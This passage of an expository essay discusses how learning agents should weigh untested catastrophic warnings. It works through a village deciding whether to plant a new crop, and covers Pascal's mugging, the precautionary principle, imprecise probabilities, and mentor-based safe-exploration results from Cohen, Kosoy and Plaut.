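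Readers of the forum post disagreed about whether there was a problem. The post reduces the theorem to two possible environments, Heaven and Hell, which look the same as long as the agent outputs 0 and collects a small reward of ε. If the agent considers Hell more than 1/ε times as probable as Heaven, it outputs 0 forever and never finds out which one it is in. One commenter thought this was the right thing to do in that situation. Someone replied that a suitable choice of language can make Hell as probable as anyone likes, even in a world as complicated as ours. Another reader compared the agent to a person, who would be unlikely to experiment with suicide, which is good, but also unlikely to try giving up a religion or breaking any other frightening taboo.

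These judgements don't contradict each other. Cohen and colleagues evaluate the agent's choice by the agent's own probabilities, which make refusing correct. The dogmatic-prior theorem proves this by showing that π's action is the only optimal one. Leike and Hutter evaluate the agent by how it would do under other priors or in particular environments, where it can do terribly if its beliefs are badly wrong.

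An agent that never tests a warning can't learn from its own record whether the warning was true. Suppose two villages both give their warnings a 20% probability, but only the first village's seed carries the blight. Both refuse to plant, and both harvest 0.9 a season for as long as they last. By refusing, the first village has saved everything it has, while the second has given up a tenth of what it could have had. Because their histories and beliefs are identical, neither a visitor nor the villagers could tell from the harvests which village was prudent and which was needlessly timid.

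Pareto optimality, a test that doesn't rely on any prior, can't show that the dogmatic agent is irrational. A policy fails the test if another policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Hutter had proved that AIXI passes, but this doesn't set AIXI apart from other policies, because Leike and Hutter showed that every policy passes if the environments include all computable ones. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment leads to the point where the two first choose differently, and then gives a reward of 1 for ever after the policy's action and 0 for ever after the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good everywhere.

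Theorists have often proposed making the agent explore more than it otherwise would. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. This would help an agent that wrongly avoids a harmless lever. But a village that used it would have an 80% chance of picking "the seed is safe" the first time and planting. It would almost certainly plant within five picks, even though it believes planting carries a 20% chance of permanent ruin. Leike and Hutter admit that a similar exploring agent must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

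A commenter on the forum post suggested that the agent's operators could instead override its controls during an early learning phase and make it try things. Another replied by imagining a prior that gives a lot of weight to a world just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No learning phase could safely correct that belief. The same exchange describes two theories of physics that fit all the observations so far, and an experiment that would distinguish between them but would destroy the universe if one of them is true. No fixed rate of exploration can correctly decide whether to run the experiment, because the decision depends on how probable the dangerous theory is. The agent can't safely learn this by trying, so it has to judge how much probability to give the warning before it acts.

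## How should a warning that cannot be tested be weighed?

A village that refuses to plant a new crop because of an untested warning has to explain why it heeds that warning and not others. Anyone can invent a second warning, for example that another season of the old crop will ruin the soil forever, and the villagers can't safely test that one either. For any act, someone can make up one disaster that follows from doing it and another that follows from not doing it, so a village that obeyed every untested warning couldn't plant anything.

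### Warnings on both sides

The same difficulty arises for Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss from believing. One standard reply, the many-gods objection, is that a different god might reward unbelievers and punish believers. Someone who gives both gods some probability has an infinite amount at stake whether or not she believes, so the size of the stakes no longer favours belief.

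The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar complaint about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against a serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) calls the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, regulators who keep a new drug off the market protect some patients from its side effects but leave others with the disease it would have treated.

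The village can answer this objection by comparing the two warnings. If the new crop ruins the soil with probability p, it is worth 1 − p, as before. If keeping the old crop ruins the soil with probability q, the old crop is worth 0.9(1 − q). If the warnings are equally probable, they cancel out, and the village should plant the new crop because it yields more. But if p is 20%, the village should still refuse to plant the new crop unless q is above about 11%, and a warning made up to win an argument deserves a much lower probability than that.

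The philosopher Daniel Steel defends precaution along related lines in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He treats the principle as a template whose versions differ in how bad the harm has to be, how much evidence for it there has to be, and which precaution to take. Steel requires a version to be consistent, so that it never recommends both for and against the same precaution, and efficient, so that it favours cheaper precautions over more expensive ones. A version that forbids any act that could conceivably cause ruin is inconsistent, because it forbids both the new crop and the old one. A version that forbids an act only if scientists know of a plausible way for it to cause ruin might forbid the new crop and allow the old one.

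Steel's reply shows that precaution can be coherent, but its coherence depends mostly on the evidence requirement. If scientists knew of a plausible mechanism for both disasters, this version would forbid both crops again, and the villagers would have to compare the probabilities after all.

### When the stakes have no limit

Comparing probabilities may not be enough if there is no limit to the loss a warning can threaten. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet in return for a magical reward the next day. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver whatever he promises. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days for giving up one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Unlike Pascal's wager, this argument uses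 only finite amounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, wrote that he had no satisfactory resolution.

A threat can work in the same way as a promise. Suppose an act gains g if a warning is false and loses L if it is true. An agent that maximises expected utility should refuse the act if

p > g / (g + L)

As L grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. If the agent's utilities have no limit and it holds its probability p fixed, anyone can make it refuse by describing a bad enough disaster.

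A limit on utility prevents this. If the possible gain is g and no loss can be greater than B, a warning with a probability below g/(g + B) cannot justify refusing, whatever the disaster. The village can gain 0.1 and lose at most 0.9, so it can ignore any warning less probable than 10%. The same holds for learning agents whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a dogmatic prior has to make permanent zero reward probable.

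The limit has a price, though. Suppose Pascal values n happy days at

10⁶n / (n + 10⁶)

This is close to n when n is small, and it never reaches a million. The mugger's offer is now worth less than a ten-billionth of a happy day in expectation, so Pascal keeps his wallet. But he would value a second billion happy days only about as much as his first 500. If he values losses in the same way, he thinks a disaster that destroys two billion happy days is barely worse than one that destroys one billion. A limit also doesn't make all small probabilities irrelevant. If the worst possible loss is a million times the gain, a two-in-a-million chance that the warning is true is enough to justify refusing.

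Pascal might instead keep his utilities unlimited and lower his probability as the promise grows. Hiller and Hasan (2023) test this reply by continuing the dialogue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. Their Pascal assigns a probability of 1/(10⁶(x + 1,000)) to the mugger delivering x days of bliss, so no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then says that if he is going to promise x days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising the same. When Pascal adds up the expected value of every promise the mugger might make, the total has no limit, even after he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is so improbable. He could switch to probabilities that fall faster, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

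Hiller and Hasan's own answer is a "many muggers" version of the many-gods objection. The mugger has drawn Pascal's attention to one wildly improbable reward for handing over the wallet, but keeping it could bring equally improbable rewards. Some other stranger, for example, might reward Pascal for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think the possible rewards for either choice are worth more.

Pascal should still take some small probabilities into account. Driving a car has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel out. The chance that the mugger will knock Pascal out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute, but Pascal can lower all of those chances at once by stepping back.

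Hiller and Hasan's answer works well against someone who claims to have magical powers, but less well against stories that are partly true. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), Balfour replaces the magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and realistic probabilities that everyday acts will affect it. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of these effects cancel out too, but they accept that their reply works only where the possibilities are symmetrical. Rough symmetry is enough when the stakes are limited, but unlimited stakes require exact symmetry. If one possibility is more probable than its opposite by even one part in a quadrillion, a large enough disaster makes that difference decisive.

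### What makes a warning credible

The villagers need a way to distinguish the blight warning from invented ones. They can do this without planting if the warning, were it true, would make something they can safely observe more or less likely. After making the observation, they can use Bayes's rule to update the odds that the warning is true, multiplying them by the probability of the observation if the warning is true divided by its probability if the warning is false.

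Suppose the villagers know that a certain fungus ruins soil forever, and think there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the new seed carries it. They also know that soaking the seed in a sealed jar turns the water cloudy nine times in ten if the seed is infected and three times in ten if it is healthy.

| | Chance if the warning is true | Chance if it is false | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
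|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water turns cloudy | 90% | 30% | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Water stays clear | 10% | 70% | 1 to 28 | 3% |

If the water stays clear, the probability falls below 10% and the village should plant. If it turns cloudy, the case for refusing gets stronger. The expected lifetime value rises from 0.9 to 0.938, so a single jar of water provides almost half the benefit of the botanist who can tell at a glance whether the seed is infected.

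Invented warnings usually make no predictions of this kind. Suppose someone warns that a hidden spirit will ruin the soil if the village plants the new crop. Nothing the villagers see before they plant, including the old crop's harvests, can change the probability of this warning. It could still be true, but the villagers have only their prior to rely on, and they have no more reason to believe this warning than countless other invented ones. If they can think of 1,000 equally arbitrary warnings, and at most one of them is true, each has a probability of at most 0.1%.

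A warning also becomes more credible if people have confirmed its mechanism elsewhere. The villagers might be unsure about both the seed and the fungus. Their 20% could then be the product of a 40% chance that the seed carries the fungus and a 50% chance that the fungus would ruin their soil. If they learn that the same fungus has permanently ruined similar soil in another country, the second figure rises to nearly 100%, and the probability that the warning is true doubles to about 40%. If they learn instead that an ordinary frost kills the fungus, and their winters are cold, that probability falls almost to zero. Either conclusion depends on how closely the conditions elsewhere match those in the village.

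A warning that cannot be tested is still evidence if the person giving it would be less likely to give it when there was no danger. Suppose new seed has a 20% chance of being infected. A botanist with a long record warns people about 90% of infected seed and only 5% of healthy seed, so her warning multiplies the odds of infection by 18 and raises the probability to 82%. A merchant who sells the old seed might warn people about 95% of infected new seed and 90% of healthy new seed, so his warning raises the probability only to 21%. He may well be right, but because he profits when people heed him, he would probably have given the same warning about healthy seed.

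Sometimes a person's claim should even make us think it less likely to be true. Hiller and Hasan point out that someone with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's request is evidence that he has no such powers. If a person with those powers would be only a thousandth as likely to ask for the wallet as an ordinary thief, the request divides the odds that the mugger has them by 1,000.

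A good record is hard to earn for warnings about disasters. If no village ever planted the seeds the botanist warned about, nobody would know how many of her warnings were false. Her record has to come from warnings that people could check, such as those about blights that destroy only one harvest. The villagers must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the botanist warned them because she saw the water in the jar turn cloudy, they can't multiply the odds by 18 for her warning and then by 3 for the cloudy water.

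### When no single probability is defensible

Even with evidence like this, the villagers may be unable to settle on one probability that the warning is true. One reasonable reading of the evidence might put it at 5%, and another at 40%. Some decision theorists represent this kind of uncertainty with a set of probability distributions. The worst-case rule is then to choose the act whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest.

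For the village, planting is worth between 0.6 and 0.95, and the old crop is worth 0.9 for certain. The lowest value for planting is 0.6, so under the rule the village should keep the old crop. The result would be the same if the range ran from 0.01% to 40%, because only the upper end matters here. The rule does allow some risk. If the range were 2% to 8%, planting would be worth at least 0.92, and the village should plant.

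Free evidence can have negative value under this rule. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, credit earlier examples of this to Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld in 2008 and to Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern in 2004. The examples depend on dilation, in which every possible result of an observation turns a precise probability into a wide range.

In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

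Before the agent hears which urn the coin flip selected, the probability of black is exactly 50%, because any extra black marbles in urn X are matched by equally fewer in urn Y. Once the agent knows the urn, the probability could be anything from 0 to 100%.

| What the agent knows | Probability of black | Expected value of betting | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the coin was fair | 50% | 1 | Bet |
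| The marble came from X | 0% to 100% | −1 to 3 | Don't bet |
| The marble came from Y | 0% to 100% | −1 to 3 | Don't bet |

If the agent learns which urn it is, it will turn down the bet and get 0. If it doesn't, it will take the bet, which has an expected value of 1. It should therefore be willing to pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn it is, even though the information is free.

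The village could face the same problem. Suppose the villagers know that 8% of the new seed carries blight, so planting is worth 0.92. Half the seed comes from each of two valleys, but nobody knows how the blight is split between them. If the villagers learn which valley their seed came from, the probability of blight could be anything from 0 to 16%. The lowest value of planting falls to 0.84, so they keep the old crop and get 0.9, which is less than the 0.92 they would have expected from planting without knowing the valley.

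Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that ignoring information can be sensible in such cases. They imagine a doctor deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. She knows that a third of her patients have tuberculosis and the rest have flu, but not how the rates vary between neighbourhoods. She then learns the patient's address. If she ignores it and always diagnoses flu, she is wrong a third of the time. If she updates on it, the probability of tuberculosis could be anything, so under the worst-case rule she tosses a coin and is wrong half the time.

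Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the address gives the best worst-case result if the address could be related to the disease in any way. But if the doctor knows something about that relation, ignoring the address may be a mistake. For example, she should use it if she knows the exact rate of tuberculosis in each neighbourhood.

### More permissive rules and fixed plans

Bradley and Steele explain the problem by comparing the agent to a committee, with one member for each admissible probability distribution. Mrs Black thinks that urn X contains all the black marbles, and Mr White thinks that it contains all the white ones. As Good's theorem implies, each would like to know which urn it is if they alone could decide whether to bet. But both know that the committee follows the worst-case rule and will turn down the bet whichever urn it is, so they agree that the committee shouldn't find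 out.

Bradley and Steele propose a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every admissible distribution favours some other option. After learning about the urn, the committee may then bet or not, and nobody can predict which. For Mrs Black, learning about the urn could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on the committee's later choices. Paying a small fee to avoid learning is worth slightly less than 1, which lies within that range, so she can't rule out either option. Bradley and Steele prove that under their rule free evidence is always a permissible choice, but that paying to avoid it is sometimes permissible too. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better.

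This is a reasonable way to treat free evidence, but it gives the village little guidance about planting. If the probability is between 5% and 40%, planting could be worth more or less than the old crop, so the rule allows the villagers to plant or refuse. It requires them to refuse only if every admissible probability is above 10%.

Another approach is to keep the worst-case rule but apply it to whole plans. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a pseudonymous co-author introduced in 2020, includes an update rule that works this way. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent still counts the value its plan would have had in them.

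Suppose the agent plans to bet whichever urn the coin picks, and then hears that it was X. Betting in both cases is worth exactly 1, however the marbles are divided. Betting only when the urn is Y could be worth as little as −0.5, because Y might contain no black marbles. The agent therefore takes the bet, and learning which urn was picked has done it no harm. An agent can always plan to ignore free evidence, so if it sticks to its best plan, looking can't leave it worse off by its own worst-case standard. The drawback is that the agent's decision about X now depends partly on what would have happened with Y, even though it knows that the marble didn't come from Y.

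### An experiment with a trapped arm

Aryal and colleagues tested an agent of this kind in a simple game with two arms, like the levers on a slot machine. One arm has a 70% chance of paying 1 and the other a 30% chance, and the agent doesn't know at first which is which. The game takes place either in a safe world, where these are the only payoffs, or in a risky world, where each pull of the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000.

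The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one and judged each arm by the worse of the two kinds of world, although it used ordinary probabilities to learn which arm gave more reward. Some Bayesian agents were greedy, always choosing the arm with the higher expected reward, and others used Thompson sampling. The table gives regret in terms of expected reward.

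| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its initial probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 |
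| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 |

In the mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesian agents that assigned danger a very low probability, but the greedy Bayesian with the right prior did just as well. The experiment shows that an agent can do much worse if it underestimates a danger, and that it can avoid this loss in performance without knowing how probable the danger is.

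The regret figures fit a game of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of the large loss on each pull of the trapped arm. On these numbers, each pull of that arm in a risky world adds an average of 9.6 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once. In a safe world, each pull of the worse-paying arm adds 0.4, so a median regret of 39.6 means the agent typically chose that arm on 99 of its 100 pulls. It learned which arm paid better and then avoided it, in worlds where that arm was almost always harmless. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback of the agent's caution.

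A Bayesian could have avoided the disaster without an accurate prior. With a 1% chance of the large loss, the better-paying arm is the worse choice whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4%. A greedy Bayesian that put that probability at 10% or 50% would therefore have avoided the arm, much as the infra-Bayesian agent did. The agents that failed had started with a prior of 1% when the true probability was 99%.

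The game is also less dangerous than the village's problem. An agent that loses 1,000 can go on playing, so the trapped arm isn't a trap in the strict sense. Even a careful agent can risk a pull or two to find out which arm gives the higher reward, but a village can't risk even one planting if it might ruin the soil.

The infra-Bayesian agent's designers also helped it by telling it exactly which danger to consider. Suppose they had added an invented warning, a third kind of world in which the trap is on the worse-paying arm. An agent that chose one arm at a time by its worst case would then value the better-paying arm at −9.3 per pull and the other at −9.7. It would pull the better-paying arm, even in a world where that arm had the trap. An agent using the worst-case rule doesn't need to know how probable a warning is, but someone still has to decide which warnings to include, using evidence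 from outside the rule.

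## Can the evidence be had without taking the risk?

Outside evidence can come from someone who already knows which acts are dangerous. The botanist who could tell at a glance whether the seed was blighted was worth 0.08 to the village, because looking at the seed harmed nobody. Theorists of learning agents generalize the botanist to a mentor, a person or system that an agent can ask to choose an action on its behalf. The agent watches what the mentor does and what happens next. If the mentor knows the danger, this comes close to the free observation in Good's theorem, because asking barely changes the world or the agent's options.

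How much the village gains depends on the mentor. Suppose the mentor is a visiting farmer whom the village lets choose the crop each season, and the village switches to the new crop for good once she has planted it and the soil has survived. The probability that the warning is true is 20%, and the discount factor is 0.99.

| The visiting farmer | Expected lifetime value | Net value of asking |
|---|---|---|
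| Knows the truth and always plants the better crop | 0.98 | +0.08 |
| Knows the truth, but plants a safe new crop only one season in ten | 0.973 | +0.073 |
| Always plants the old crop out of habit | 0.90 | 0 |
| Doesn't know the truth, and plants the new crop one season in ten | 0.808 | −0.092 |

The second farmer is almost as useful as the first, because the village needs to see her plant the new crop only once. The third does no harm but teaches the village nothing. If the village asks the fourth, someone else runs the dangerous test, but still on the village's soil.

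### An agent that asks when it expects to learn

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, also designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. When the mentor isn't exploring, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. It was difficult to decide when Mentee should ask the mentor to explore.

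Mentee considers how much it would expect to learn by letting the mentor act for one step, two steps, three steps and so on. Let Gₘ be the expected information gain from m steps, meaning how far Mentee expects its beliefs about the world and about the mentor to move. Leaving out a detail about when each stretch begins, the probability that Mentee asks is

Σₘ 1/(m(m + 1)) × min(1, ηGₘ/m)

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. Mentee has to consider longer stretches because some facts come to light only after several steps.

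Under this rule, the probability of asking falls to zero, because Mentee starts with a limited amount of uncertainty and so has only a limited amount to learn. For the village, a 20% probability that the seed is blighted amounts to about 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and no mentor can be expected to remove more than that. If Mentee kept asking with a probability of at least 1%, for example, it would have to keep expecting to learn something, and over an endless life it would learn an infinite amount.

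Once the mentor has little left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict how much reward it would get by following the mentor. If its own plans were getting less, it would notice and change them. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, provided that Mentee doesn't become ever more far-sighted. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, and Mentee may end up doing better than the mentor.

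In the early grid test, Mentee asked its mentor for help on about 6.7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and its three asymptotically optimal rivals. The rivals fell into traps, while the mentor avoided them but otherwise moved at random. The test shows that the idea can work, but not how far it extends, because the world was small and the mentor never made a fatal mistake.

Cohen and colleagues warn that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that it may still destroy itself while exploiting what it believes. If Mentee ran the village and gave the warning a probability of 5%, it would plant the new crop in any season when it didn't happen to ask, because 0.95 is more than 0.9.

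Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee also applies only from wherever the agent now stands, so a ruined Mentee still satisfies the theorem.

### Leaving the first time to the mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addressed the danger from Mentee's own choices. Its agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a set share of its belief, such as 95%. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of those models, and follows the policy for which that reward is highest.

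This is a worst-case rule in which the agent's beliefs determine which warnings count. If the village were 95% pessimistic and gave the warning a probability of 7%, it would still consider the world with the blight and would grow the old crop, even though planting the new one has higher expected utility. If it gave the warning a probability of 3%, the safe world alone would have a probability of 97%, so the village would ignore the blight and plant the new crop. To guard against less probable disasters, the designer has to raise the threshold above 95%.

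If the list includes warnings that each crop is fatal, the worst case is zero whatever the agent does, so it asks the mentor. It is also more likely to ask when the mentor seems able to earn much more than the agent's own pessimistic estimate.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any event in a very broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it unless its mentor has already done so. The designers don't have to describe the disaster in advance, or even think of it. The proof assumes that one of the agent's models of the world is correct, and in general no computer could carry out the agent's calculations.

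The result also shows that a mentor can protect an agent from dangers she doesn't know about. A farmer who has never dug up a certain hillside keeps her apprentice off it, even if neither of them knows that digging would start a landslide. Cohen and Hutter contrast this with a mentor who only watches and steps in when something looks dangerous. That mentor has to recognise the danger, which may be impossible when it comes from a long and unfamiliar series of actions.

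### Sampling hypotheses without falling into traps

A stricter guarantee than Mentee's counts every reward the agent loses from the beginning, including rewards lost through its own ruin, which Mentee's guarantee can leave out. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves such a guarantee. It requires that, in every state, the mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and has at least some small probability of taking the best action. She may choose badly most of the time, as long as her mistakes aren't permanent.

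The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a world and how the mentor behaves in it. From time to time it picks one by Thompson sampling and plans as if it were true. On its own, this method would almost certainly lead the village to plant, so Kosoy's agent adds a check before each action. It hands the choice to the mentor if, under at least one remaining hypothesis, the mentor would never take that action in that state.

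Suppose the village uses this method with the second farmer in the table. When it picks the hypothesis "the seed is safe", it wants to plant the new crop. But the farmer would never plant blighted seed, so the village lets her choose. If she plants the new crop, the blight hypothesis is ruled out, and the village can plant it from then on. Cohen and colleagues summarise the method as taking an action only after seeing the mentor take it from the same state, which is how an action usually passes the check.

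The agent also drops any hypothesis that becomes too improbable, so it eventually stops asking. If the village asked 57 times and the farmer planted the old crop every time, the probability that the seed is safe would fall below 1%. With a cut-off of 1%, the village would then settle on the old crop for good. If the seed is safe, the chance of this mistake is about one in 400.

Kosoy's guarantee improves as the agent's horizon gets longer. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on the share of value the agent loses falls to a tenth, while the limit on how often it asks rises only about tenfold. The main restriction is that the guarantee covers only finite sets of hypotheses, states and actions. This matters because an agent with finitely many states can eventually ask about all of them, but a doctor or a driver never meets exactly the same situation twice.

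### Ask constantly or almost surely fail

To deal with situations that never repeat, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, changed what the agent is trying to achieve. In each round it faces a new situation and either acts or asks the mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The payoffs are multiplied together, because the agent has to survive every round:

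overall chance of survival = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, yet it does very well by the usual standard because it loses only 0.001 per round on average. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total shortfall against the mentor, not just its average shortfall, to shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. They also assume that the agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how probable it was.

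They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose situations fall at random along a line divided into 10,000 stretches. In each stretch, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of up to one in 20,000, with no pattern to which is which. An agent that faces a million rounds and asks the mentor for help in 1,000 of them will still know nothing about at least 9,000 stretches. It has to guess in those, so it chooses the wrong action in roughly 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of surviving them all is less than one in 10,000, although the mentor would certainly survive.

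The agent could ask more often, but over a longer run the stretches could be narrower and more numerous. Under the theorem, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 100% for any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero.

### When the mentor's rule can be learned

In that example, nothing the mentor does in one stretch helps the agent predict what she would do in the next. Real mentors usually follow simpler rules. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose blood reading is above some cut-off. An agent that knows she uses a cut-off, but not its value, can learn a lot from each answer. If she treats a patient with a reading of 50, the agent can infer that she would also treat one with a reading of 60.

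The VC dimension of a set of rules measures how flexible the set is. It is the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. Cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1, because given two patients with different readings, no cut-off leads the doctor to treat only the one with the lower reading. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's rule comes from a known set with a finite VC dimension, and no adversary can place each new case where it does most harm, the agent can make both its total added risk and its rate of asking fall to zero as the number of rounds grows. They prove the same for cases chosen in any way if the set meets a stricter test of learnability.

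The algorithm tracks which candidate rules have matched the mentor's answers and usually follows one of the best. It queries the mentor at random from time to time. It also does so whenever the current case is too far from every recorded case in which the mentor took the proposed action. Following the best rules keeps mistakes rare, and querying the mentor about unfamiliar cases keeps each mistake small.

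The last part works only if similar cases carry similar risks. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. For situations x and x′, copying what the mentor did in x′ when the agent is really in x must not cost more than

L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a fixed number. If L is 1 and the agent never copies from a case more than 0.001 away, each mistake adds at most 0.1% to the risk of catastrophe. Ten such mistakes add at most 1%.

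Plaut and colleagues' sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, in worlds with traps, no restarts and infinitely many states. Roughly, an agent that adds only 1% to the chance of straying permanently from where the mentor would have gone can lose only about 1% of the mentor's reward that way. So an algorithm that avoids catastrophe well enough also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it isn't guaranteed to outperform a mediocre mentor.

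The limit on how often it asks is weak when situations vary in many ways. If n numbers describe a situation, the number of requests in T steps is at most on the order of

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

Ignoring constants, this limit is about 32,000 requests in a million steps when n is 1, but about 530,000 when n is 10. In the second case, the limit falls to one request per hundred steps only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar each situation is, which no existing detector can do.

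### Mentors who tire and mentors who are missing

All these proofs assume a mentor who follows the same policy forever. Mou (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, points out that people's reliability changes with fatigue and bias, in fields such as radiology and aviation, and that most research on handing decisions to experts ignores this. Mou's system uses the expert's recent record to decide when to defer, and it made better decisions than earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. This record is available when errors are frequent and survivable. It would be little help with a mentor whose first serious error is fatal, because her record would contain no earlier serious errors to learn from.

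*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes asking for help as a problem of when to stop. An agent that carries on alone may find out whether it needs help, but it may also take an irreversible step in the meantime, so an agent that waits to ask until it is sure it is in trouble will sometimes ask too late.

Often there is nobody to ask, and Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can abstain instead. They show that some caution about unfamiliar cases is essential, because an agent that commits in its first round without checking how unfamiliar the case is can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar cases are common enough. But the more rounds their own agent has ahead of it, the wider the range of cases in which it is willing to commit, because a longer run can absorb a larger single loss. The village reasons the same way about a blight that costs one harvest,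 but this reasoning doesn't apply to a loss that ends the run.

### Keeping a way back

An agent without a mentor can also restrict itself to places from which it could return. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to a skier who stays out of a valley that has no lift. Their agent may follow an exploration policy only if, whenever someone called it back, it would have at least a chosen probability δ of getting home:

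probability of returning home from wherever it has got to ≥ δ

The agent has to calculate its probability of getting back out using a single plan for the return. Suppose a cellar has two far doors, one leading out and the other into a pit, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It knows that a way out exists, but whichever door it plans to take, its probability of getting out is only 50%.

Working out exactly which policies pass this test is too hard for a computer in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter test that is easier to calculate. They tried it on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get stuck in any steep crater. The table shows how much exploration reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain.

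| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover that explored without restriction learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the others, those that accepted more risk learned more.

The requirement limits risk without weighing it against what the agent might gain. A village that gives the warning a 20% probability has an 80% chance of being able to go back after planting, so the requirement forbids planting if δ is 90%. Planting has an expected value of 0.8, so forbidding it is correct if the old crop is worth 0.9 but wrong if the old crop is worth only 0.5.

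The rover also started with a map made from orbit and could measure heights at a distance, as the walker could with her binoculars. The village has no such source of evidence. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that learning about a place before visiting it is critical for safety. A rule about returning would not help an agent that could discover the depth of a crater only by driving into it.

### Spreading out from safe ground

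An agent can use similarity to learn about places it can't see. For example, someone crossing a frozen lake might need ice at least 10 cm thick. Where she stands it measures 20 cm, give or take 1 cm, and she knows that the thickness never changes by more than 2 cm per metre. She has 9 cm to spare after allowing for error, so all the ice within 4.5 metres must be safe. She can walk that far, measure again and extend the area she knows is safe.

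*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) defines the safe set in this way. A new point x joins it if some point z already in the set satisfies

q(z) − ε − L × d(x, z) ≥ 0

Here q is the safety margin, ε allows for error, L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change, and d is distance. The agent must also be able to reach the new point and return without leaving safe ground.

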